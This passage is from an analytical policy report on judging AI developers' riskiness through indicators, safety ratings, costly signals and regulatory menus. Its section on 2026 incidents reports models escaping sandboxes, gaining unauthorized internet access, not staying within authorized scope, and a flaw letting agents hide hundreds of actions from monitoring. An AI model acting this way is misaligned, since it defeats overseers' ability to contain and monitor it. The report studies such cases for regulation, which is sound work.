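If half of all developers are risky, even one that has the indicator is more likely to be risky than a developer picked at random in the original example. If only 5% are risky, nearly three quarters of those that lack the indicator are safe, so a regulator that fined them all would mostly punish safe developers. When almost all developers are risky, targeting audits adds little because random audits work nearly as well.

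Nobody knows what share of AI developers are risky. A regulator could estimate it from random audits, but if 20 audits found 4 risky developers, the true number among the 100 could plausibly be from about 7 to 41. Two officials who start with different estimates of the share can therefore interpret the same indicator correctly and still disagree about how likely a developer is to be risky. They could still agree on how common the indicator is among safe developers and among risky ones, so anyone who studies an indicator should publish those two percentages and let readers supply their own estimate of the share that are risky.

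### Indicators that move together

Suppose the regulator finds another indicator that 90% of safe developers and 30% of risky ones have. If a developer has both indicators, and the two are independent among developers of the same type, the regulator can multiply the odds that the developer is safe by 3 twice, from 4:1 to 36:1. The developer then has a 2.7% chance of being risky.

But suppose the new indicator is a certificate that an agency automatically gives to every developer with the old indicator. The same 78 developers then have both, and 6 of them are still risky, so the correct probability is still 7.7%. A regulator that multiplied twice would understate the risk by a factor of nearly three.

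Most real pairs of indicators fall somewhere between independence and duplication. The multiplier for the new indicator should be based only on developers that already have the old one. If 95% of the safe developers with the old indicator and 80% of the risky ones with it also have the new indicator, the multiplier is 95/80, or about 1.2. The chance of being risky falls only from 7.7% to 6.6%.

Published ratings of AI developers overlap in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on, among other things, their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. For these grades, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ranking of the same frameworks. The institute's reviewers did their own scoring, but an insurer that treated the two ratings as independent would still count much of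 the same evidence twice. The institute also gives credit for signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the insurer shouldn't add a separate bonus for signing.

### What the ratings of developers measure

To test an indicator of care on real developers, one needs another measure of how careful they are. Ratings by outside organisations are an obvious candidate.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. It collected evidence under 37 indicators, and seven experts gave the companies letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

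Most of the evidence came from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Of the nine companies it ranked, the five that answered its survey took the top five places. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but a careful company that disliked publicity would also score badly. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, came last. It objected that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

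*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and set a higher standard. The index measures how open a company is, not how careful it is. A company earns a point for publishing how much water it used in training, and it could earn points for candidly describing weak safeguards.

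A lasting trait should also produce fairly stable scores. Among the six companies that the researchers have scored in every edition, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Either these companies changed a great deal in two years or the index measured something less permanent than a risk type.

Other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so it assesses what companies promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found such promises an unreliable guide to practice. The newest rating, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), tests the models directly instead of using company documents. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with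 how often it answers harmless ones. A developer can't easily raise this score with better paperwork, but one whose model refuses reliably may still protect the model poorly against theft.

### Does compute predict these ratings?

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five large American developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts every type of chip into the equivalent number of H100s. The table lists these estimates beside the two ratings that cover all five firms. The xAI figure is the estimate for SpaceXAI, which is what Epoch AI has called the company since SpaceX acquired it.

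| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | AI Safety Index score, out of 4.3 | Order among the five in the Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 2.28 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2.01 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 2.66 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 1.32 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.65 | 5 |

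Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of firms and d is the difference between a firm's two ranks. The compute and AI Safety Index ranks differ by one place for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, differ by two for Anthropic, and are the same for Meta and xAI. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. For compute and the Transparency Index, ρ is 0.6.

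A correlation of 0.7 among only five firms is weak evidence. Five firms can be ordered in 120 ways, and 28 of these give a correlation of at least 0.7 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a result this strong 23% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual 5% test. The result also depends heavily on xAI, which is last on both measures. Without xAI, the correlation falls to 0.4. Among the three best-rated firms, Anthropic has the highest score and the least compute.

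The compute estimates are also uncertain. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity, measured in electrical power, at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. If Anthropic had 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would rank below Meta, and the correlation with the AI Safety Index would drop to 0.4.

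The choice between chips used and chips owned matters even more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI also lists Meta among the four largest owners, and its *AI Chip Owners* notes that before SpaceX bought xAI, xAI owned most of the chips it used. Ranking the five firms by the chips they or their parent companies own would therefore put Google first, then Meta, then xAI, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last. The correlation with the AI Safety Index is then −0.56. With the same firms and safety ratings, a regulator who counted chips owned would conclude that developers with more compute are less careful, while one who counted chips used would conclude the opposite.

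Adding more firms would help, but the available ones raise other problems. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI says it believes these five developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. The other four companies in the AI Safety Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) therefore probably had less, and their average score is 0.64, compared with 1.78 for the five. But all four are Chinese or European, and three didn't answer the survey. Their low scores could reflect less compute, national differences in disclosure, or an index that suits American companies.

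The three highest scorers on the Transparency Index are IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which is among Epoch AI's five. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about one seventeenth of the EU's threshold. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

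Epoch AI and the two rating teams gathered their data for other purposes, so the data are a poor test of whether compute predicts care. Theory also doesn't settle whether developers with more compute are more or less careful. A regulator should therefore treat the likelihood ratio of compute for care as close to 1, using compute to judge harm potential and other evidence to judge care.

### What the incidents of 2026 can show

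An insurer wants to know what goes wrong at a developer, but a rating is an opinion about the developer's practices. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests. Artificial Analysis, without naming companies, writes that recent incidents show models persistently and resourcefully pursuing whatever goal they receive, often with harmful side effects.

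All four companies are rich in compute, so the incidents might seem to show that such developers are careless. However, the same four have the four highest overall scores in the AI Safety Index. They also have the four highest grades for risk assessment, the domain that covers how a company tests its models and whether it lets outsiders test them. A model can misbehave in a test only if someone runs the test. The public then learns of it only if someone notices and discloses what happened:

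incidents on record = incidents that happen × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year, detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those it detects (all the figures in this part are invented). It will have 6 on record. Another has 30 incidents, detects 10% and discloses 30% of those, so it will have about 1 on record. The second developer looks better because it has about a sixth as many incidents on record, even though it had three times as many incidents.

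By Bayes' rule, a year without reported incidents can be weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being risky, and the chance of at least one incident in a year is 10% for a safe developer and 50% for a risky one. If outsiders learn of every incident, a year with none reported lowers the chance that the developer is risky to 12%. If they learn of only a fifth of incidents, it lowers the chance only to about 19%. If safe developers report 90% of their incidents and risky ones report 10%, it raises the chance slightly, to 21%. A reported incident would then be evidence that the developer is safe, because 9% of safe developers would report one, compared with 5% of risky ones. Nobody has established which case is closest to the truth, so a developer with no reported incidents may be safe, or it may have had incidents that outsiders never learned of.

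A developer's size also distorts its incident record. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around a billion users, so it would attract more complaints and lawsuits than a small developer that took the same care. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the number of tests or users, and developers would have to disclose those numbers too.

A regulator can create the same selection problem with its own audits. If it audits only developers that lack the indicator, every risky developer it finds will lack the indicator. After a few years, the indicator would look perfect in the regulator's records, even though 6 risky developers had it.

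### What a usable calibration would need

Calibrating an indicator means estimating, from real cases, how common it is among safe developers and among risky ones. Catastrophes are too rare to use as the outcome measure. If safe developers had a 1% chance of failure each year and risky ones 5%, the 80 safe developers would have 0.8 failures a year in total and the 20 risky ones would have 1. Even ten years of complete records would contain only about 18 failures.

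A more frequent outcome would work better, as long as it doesn't depend on the developer's candour. For example, an outside team could spend the same number of hours testing each developer's safeguards and count the serious faults it finds. The team would have to test some developers that have the indicator, chosen at random. If the regulator reserved 5 of its 20 audits for them, it would find about 9.9 risky developers a year instead of 12.7, which seems a reasonable trade-off for learning whether the indicator works.

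The study would also need a comparison group of similar developers that lack the indicator. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly because they had built highly capable models, so its sample has no ordinary small developers. A study would need about 29 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and there may not be that many developers near the frontier. Researchers could instead follow the same firms over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents during 2025, and comparing its safety practices before and after that growth would at least hold the company and the country constant.

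Finally, the data should come from before anyone rewarded the indicator, because risky developers will try to acquire it once it earns them lighter treatment. It may already be too late to collect such data for the ratings. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice to each company on raising its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. For compute, Epoch AI has estimates of chip ownership going back to the beginning of 2022, before Executive Order 14110 set its compute threshold. But the Transparency Index began only in October 2023 and the AI Safety Index in 2024, so a study of that earlier period would have to judge how careful developers were from other evidence, such as old test records and interviews with former staff.

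## Reading the costly steps that developers take on their own

Calibrating an indicator takes years of data, while developers do new things every month. When a developer pauses a training run or withholds a finished model, an outsider has few similar cases to compare it with, but can still ask whether a risky developer would have found the same step worth taking.

### When only safe developers take a step

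Suppose a developer can invite an outside team to test each new model for eight weeks before release (all the figures in this example are invented). A safe developer loses $20 million through the delay and the repairs. A risky one has far more to repair and loses $80 million. Developers that accept the tests gain a benefit b, because insurers, customers and inspectors then treat them as safe. Only safe developers accept when

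cost to a safe developer ≤ b ≤ cost to a risky developer

If b is $50 million, a safe developer gains $30 million overall and a risky one would lose $30 million. The 80 safe developers in the running example accept and the 20 risky ones refuse, which is a separating outcome, so the regulator's 20 audits would find every risky developer. If b is $100 million, a safe developer gains $80 million, a risky one gains $20 million, and all 100 accept. A developer that accepts therefore still has the initial 20% chance of being risky. If b is below $20 million, nobody accepts and outsiders again learn nothing.

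A large reward can therefore make a step uninformative, although a more demanding step may again separate safe developers from risky ones. If costs rise in proportion to the length of the tests, ten weeks of testing would cost a safe developer $25 million and a risky one $100 million, which is just enough to deter risky developers when b is $100 million.

A step's high cost alone is little evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a developer gives $60 million to a university for safety research. The gift costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, so if both value a good reputation equally, both will give or neither will. Outsiders learn only that the donor can spare the money and cares a lot about what they think.

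A step can also be informative without being costly to the developer that takes it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. A developer that has kept full records of its safety tests can easily hand them over, while one that skipped the tests would have to forge them.

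The benefit may also differ between types. A risky developer may gain more from being treated as safe, since an inspection would uncover more. If that treatment is worth $50 million to a safe developer and $90 million to a risky one, both will accept the eight-week tests, because the tests still cost the safe developer $20 million and the risky one $80 million.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have studied costly signals mainly between states. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public promise that voters would be angry to see broken. They sink costs when they spend something up front, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying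 their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these two kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these possibilities gives four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example between states | Example for an AI developer |
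|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat that voters expect a leader to carry out | A public promise to hold back unsafe models |
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building a testing facility |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Paying for outside monitoring every year |
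| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | A deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its word |

Most real steps combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which was an instalment cost because the United States would have to maintain it for months. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which Quek counts as a reducible cost because it would have made fighting less costly.

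Instalment costs are a weaker signal than sunk costs in one way, because the sender may stop paying them. A developer that announces five years of funding for a safety team can cancel the funding after one. Quek suggests that such a signal may need a tied-hands commitment to support it.

### Which costs people find convincing

In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through a website for small paid tasks. He assigned each person at random to one of four experiments, one for each kind. Everyone read about country X threatening to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text then described the cost and set its size at 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. For the reducible cost, for instance, X had already paid the amount and would get all of it back if it carried out the threat. Participants rated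 how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Rise from cost 0 to cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

A small cost (2) made a threat more believable than no cost only when the cost was reducible. A large cost (10) helped clearly for sunk and reducible costs and somewhat less clearly for tied hands. The published version, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), claims in its abstract that all four kinds of cost can improve credibility when they are high. The evidence for instalments is weak, however, because if they had no effect, a gap as large as the one found between costs of 0 and 10 would still occur by chance about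 15% of the time.

The wording may explain part of the lead that reducible costs had. X paid nothing in any of the four costless versions, yet the ratings for those versions ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The reducible version had the lowest of these ratings, so it had the most room to rise. At a cost of 10, it scored almost the same as tied hands.

The experiments measured whether people believed a threat, but a regulator needs to know whether they would be right to believe it. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so sinking costs was evidence of resolve. Yet opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not a player had done so.

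Threats also differ from reassurance, which a developer offers when it claims to be safe. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder. The available steps often leave even an honest sender more vulnerable. For example, a careful developer that shows inspectors its security arrangements risks a leak. Observers also struggle to tell which concern led the sender to act. A developer may pause training because it fears for the public, because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, or because its engineers need the time.

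### The scheme comes to AI

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to have been the first paper to apply the four-part scheme to AI. It came out five months after Rosenstock's paper. It classes public commitments to test models as tied hands and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. Its instalment costs include long-term verification and tools that track the use of chips in data centres, and its reducible costs include work on models whose reasoning is easier to interpret.

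CSET also lists licensing requirements as sunk costs. A government might show its own intentions by requiring licences, but a licence that every developer must obtain does little to reveal which developers are risky unless the risky ones find it harder to get. A voluntary step is informative partly because some developers can decline it.

One of CSET's case studies compares two steps by private companies. OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's risks and safeguards, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and judged that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

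A developer whose product isn't ready, or that expects few customers, gives up little by waiting. Anthropic's delayed release was strong evidence of caution only if a less careful company in its position would have lost more by waiting, and it is hard to see why such a company would. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. The company later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that the critic thinks did push it. If the critic is right, the delay reflected Anthropic's strategy at the time rather than a lasting trait. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional.

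### Pauses, pledges and an accord in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which constrained it because breaking the promise would have lost it trust. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

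A promise like this is easy to make for a developer that expects to have its safeguards ready, or for one that plans to break its word unnoticed. It is hard to make only for a developer that expects to fall short and would feel bound. Withdrawing the promise could therefore be a sign of candour, since a dishonest company could have left the text in place and ignored it. It could also have been strategic, if the promise was about to block a profitable model. *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, a critical commentary by Savine, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaking that month of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which fits both readings. More useful evidence would be internal records from February, which could show whether a model was close to failing the old standard, and Anthropic's conduct the next time it has a clear lead but inadequate safeguards.

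Anthropic also bore the consequences of a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had designated it a supply chain risk. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says the dispute centers on questions such as the use of language models in lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. A company with little government business would lose less from such a dispute, and one that wanted to impress its staff or customers might even gain from it. The dispute is some evidence of Anthropic's resolve about military use, but much weaker evidence of how carefully it tests and guards its models.

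Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

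At the rental price used earlier, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 11 days would cost about $48 million. The cost to OpenAI could be much lower if it used the chips to serve customers in the meantime. A developer that had to repair its systems anyway would also lose little by pausing. Public incidents raise the benefit of pausing for both careful and careless developers. That benefit may then exceed the cost for both, as in the example where it was $100 million.

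The repairs are better evidence than the length of the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. This supports the view that it paused to make its systems safer, although most of the account comes from OpenAI. A sceptic would say it paused just long enough to calm officials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,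 but the reviewers had not verified this when they published on 22 October.

Independent confirmation of those fixes would favour the innocent explanation. A pause would be stronger evidence if it followed an incident that nobody outside OpenAI was likely to discover, or if it let a competitor launch first.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal safety tests. Holding it back may have been responsible, but even a careless developer has a reason not to sell a product that goes beyond its customers' instructions. OpenAI would also have lost little revenue if the model was commercially disappointing or if it lacked the chips to serve it. Outside tests of the shelved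 model and its eventual successor could show whether OpenAI fixed the fault. If OpenAI instead released much the same model once a rival had a better one, that would support the view that its decision was strategic.

University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Paying customers might have welcomed those capabilities, but much of the harm would have fallen on others, so a developer that ignored harm to others would have had less reason to hold the model back. This evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic still gave selected partners access and scarcity can be good marketing.

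In September 2026 Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Such a pledge is easy to make, and once Anthropic had made it, even an insincere rival had a reason to follow, because staying silent would have looked worse. Actually admitting evaluators is easier for a careful developer, which has less to hide from them. Of the steps described here, this one has the best chance of separating safe developers from risky ones, provided that the evaluators can see unreleased models and publish what they find without the company's consent. A company that wanted only the publicity would probably resist those terms. METR and Redwood's unflattering findings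 about OpenAI are modest evidence that outside reviewers can publish bad news.

Signing the White House accord of 29 September does not help outsiders tell the signatories apart, since Anthropic, which came first in the AI Safety Index, and xAI, which failed, both signed. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord may still be useful as a common starting point for audits, and it may also be an attempt to head off binding law. Outsiders will learn more from which companies appoint an independent auditor, how much access they give it, and whether they support or oppose a law that would impose the same duties.

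### Types that change and prizes that dwarf the cost

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They raise two objections to costly signals. First, a state's intentions change as new people take office and existing leaders' aims evolve, perhaps towards aggression as dominance comes within reach. Second, the prize may grow so large that an aggressive state would make any sacrifice today to appear restrained until it could strike.

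Their model formalizes the second objection. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and it can send a signal at a cost of m. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B does not attack, A later gains an overwhelming advantage. Exploiting that advantage is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

Suppose B attacks unless A pays a sunk cost m. A restrained A gains only peace, so it will pay at most c, which is what peace is worth to it. An aggressive A gains both peace and a prize worth V, so it will pay up to c + V. The aggressive type will pay any price that the restrained type will, so B can't conclude from the payment that A is restrained.

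Tied hands can still work if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least V. Both types then make the promise and keep it. B never learns which type it faces but is safe anyway, because the penalty deters A. Patell and Guest doubt that a penalty could be this large in practice. A state with overwhelming power may no longer care how others treat it, and its own voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary.

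The impossibility result only partly applies to firms. In Patell and Guest's model, a signal costs both types the same. That fits a gift to a university, but third-party testing costs a risky developer more because it has more faults to repair. Testing can therefore separate risky developers from safe ones if the extra cost to a risky developer exceeds its extra benefit from looking safe.

The prize is also a serious problem for firms. Suppose that cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning $1 trillion in future profits by 5 percentage points (invented figures). The expected gain is $50 billion, more than 600 times the $80 million that outside testing costs the risky developer in the example. But a company that wins a market usually remains subject to courts and tax authorities, so outsiders can punish it afterwards, up to the value of what it owns. The argument about states would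 apply more fully to a company so powerful that its government could no longer discipline it.

Firms seem at least as likely as states to change type. A board can replace a chief executive, and a buyer can replace the board. Savine reports that the head of safeguards research at Anthropic resigned in February 2026 and that three other senior safety researchers left within days. Such departures can remove the people whose views an earlier signal reflected, though they do not prove that a company has become less careful.

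In Patell and Guest's model, B holds back after a reassuring signal only if the probability p that A has since turned aggressive satisfies

p ≤ c / (B's loss if A exploits its advantage)

A regulator can use the same rule to decide when a signal is too old to trust. In the running example, a risky developer causes $4 million more expected harm a year than a safe one if a failure costs $100 million. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and removes that extra harm. The regulator should then trust an earlier signal only while the chance that the developer has become risky is at most 25%. If 10% of safe developers turn risky each year and none turn back, that chance is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three, so the regulator should audit in the third year. The regulator has an advantage over State B because it can usually check a company again, while a state may have to act before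 its rival becomes too powerful to stop.

### Removing the option

Patell and Guest reply to both objections with what they call foreclosure guarantees. A state would make a harmful action difficult or impossible, rather than attach a penalty to it. It might build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks. If rivals were sure the guarantee worked, they would no longer need to know the state's type or worry about how it might change.

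Such guarantees are hard to give. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check every known system and rule out secret ones. Research with harmless aims could still yield weapons, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest therefore consider these guarantees speculative. They add that rivals may need much less than complete reassurance if they are unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it.

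A firm may find it easier than a great power to give up an option, because it can hand control to someone stronger. For example, a developer could store a model so that nobody can release it without an independent body's consent. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause on its own because no outside body had to agree. Patell and Guest also discuss keeping chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They worry that a powerful state might take the chips back by force, which is a smaller concern with a company.

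Giving up an option also meets the separation condition in a way that a fixed payment cannot. A developer that never intended to release a dangerous model loses only some flexibility, while one that hoped to make $50 billion from it loses the whole amount. Because the risky developer's loss grows with the prize, a larger prize does not by itself make pretending worthwhile. This holds only if the developer has no second copy of the model and no hidden data centre in which to train another.

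## Designing options that make developers sort themselves

A regulator can infer risk from the costly steps developers choose to take on their own, or it can use screening, which means offering every developer the same menu of options and inferring risk from what each one picks. Fryer argues that the hardest part of regulating is working out how to get the behaviour one wants, not deciding what that behaviour is. He says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms selected more on merit than human judgment alone did. A single strict rule can drive out good products in this way, whereas a menu can be strict with risky developers and still leave safe ones a workable option.

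### A menu with two tracks

Suppose the regulator offers two tracks (the figures here are invented). On Track A, a developer opens its models and records to an outside auditor. It pays $10 million for the audit, plus a penalty of $100 million if the auditor flags a serious fault. The auditor flags 5% of safe developers and 60% of risky ones. On Track B, the developer pays a fixed yearly charge and is not audited.

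expected cost of Track A = price of the audit + flag rate × penalty

A safe developer expects Track A to cost $15 million (10 + 0.05 × 100), and a risky one expects it to cost $70 million (10 + 0.6 × 100). If the charge for Track B is between those two amounts, safe developers will choose Track A and risky ones will choose Track B. At a charge of $40 million, for example, a safe developer saves $25 million by choosing Track A, and a risky one saves $30 million by choosing Track B. The regulator can then tell which developers are risky from the tracks they choose, without relying on their honesty.

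A menu has to meet both incentive and participation constraints. Incentive constraints require each type of developer to do at least as well on its own track as on the other, so the charge here must be at least $15 million and at most $70 million. Participation constraints require each type to do at least as well on its own track as by leaving the market. A safe developer that expects a yearly profit of only $12 million would leave, because even its cheaper option costs $15 million. The regulator may not mind if a $40 million charge drives out a risky developer, but losing a safe one is a drawback.

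The range of workable charges depends on how well the auditor distinguishes the types and how large a penalty developers can pay.

| Flag rates (safe, risky) | Penalty | Cost of Track A to a safe developer | Cost of Track A to a risky developer | Charges that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 60% | $100 million | $15 million | $70 million | $15–70 million |
| 20%, 30% | $100 million | $30 million | $40 million | $30–40 million |
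| 5%, 60% | $40 million | $12 million | $34 million | $12–34 million |

With the less accurate auditor, all 100 developers would choose Track A if the charge were $45 million and Track B if it were $25 million. That auditor would also wrongly penalize about 16 of the 80 safe developers each year, compared with 4 for the more accurate one.

The last row shows the case where developers can pay no more than $40 million in penalties. Track A now costs a risky developer only $34 million, so with a charge of $40 million, both types choose Track A. A charge of $25 million would separate them again, but the regulator would have to know that developers could not pay the full penalty.

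### Acting on what the choice reveals

Once the developers have chosen, all 20 risky ones are on Track B, where nobody audits them. If risky developers expected the regulator to use its own 20 audits there, on the same terms as Track A, Track B would cost them $110 million (the $40 million charge plus $70 million for the audit). They would choose Track A instead, and the regulator would learn nothing from their choice. To keep risky and safe developers on separate tracks, the regulator has to promise not to use developers' choices to target audits, and developers have to believe it will keep that promise even after a scandal or a change of government.

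Such a promise may also be bad for the public. A charge of $40 million more than covers the $5 million of harm expected each year from a risky developer whose failure would cost $100 million. But if its failure would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $500 million a year, and the developer would avoid inspection by paying less than a tenth of that. A regulator should probably audit every developer whose failure would be that costly and offer the menu only to the others.

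Track B could also impose a restriction instead of a charge, such as a limit on training compute or on the number of users. The profit a developer gives up then serves the same purpose as the charge, and the restriction also reduces the potential harm.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some American proposals come close to a two-track menu. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* proposes that a state license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them about once a year. Developers that opt in and earn a certificate are protected from all tort liability in that state, while the others can still be sued for damages. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a milder version in Connecticut, where a pilot scheme allows the state to approve up to five such bodies. Their certificates would help a company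 in court without shielding it completely.

Unlike a fixed charge, this exchange has the weakness that legal protection is worth most to the developers that expect to cause the most harm. Suppose a failure would cost a developer $2 billion in damages. Protection is then worth $20 million to a safe developer with a 1% yearly failure rate and $100 million to a risky one with a 5% rate. The better audit in the table costs the safe developer $15 million and the risky one $70 million, so both would seek certification. To separate them, the state would have to set the penalty between $150 million and $200 million. At $180 million, certification would cost the safe developer $19 million and the risky one $118 million, so only the safe one would seek it. At that penalty, a partial shield worth half as much would attract neither developer.

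LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers. A certifier that flags many of its clients may soon lose most of them. If competition for clients reduced the flag rate for risky developers from 60% to 10%, certification would cost those developers only $28 million on average, even with the $180 million penalty, and they would all want it. The state could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

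### Setting terms by a fixed trait

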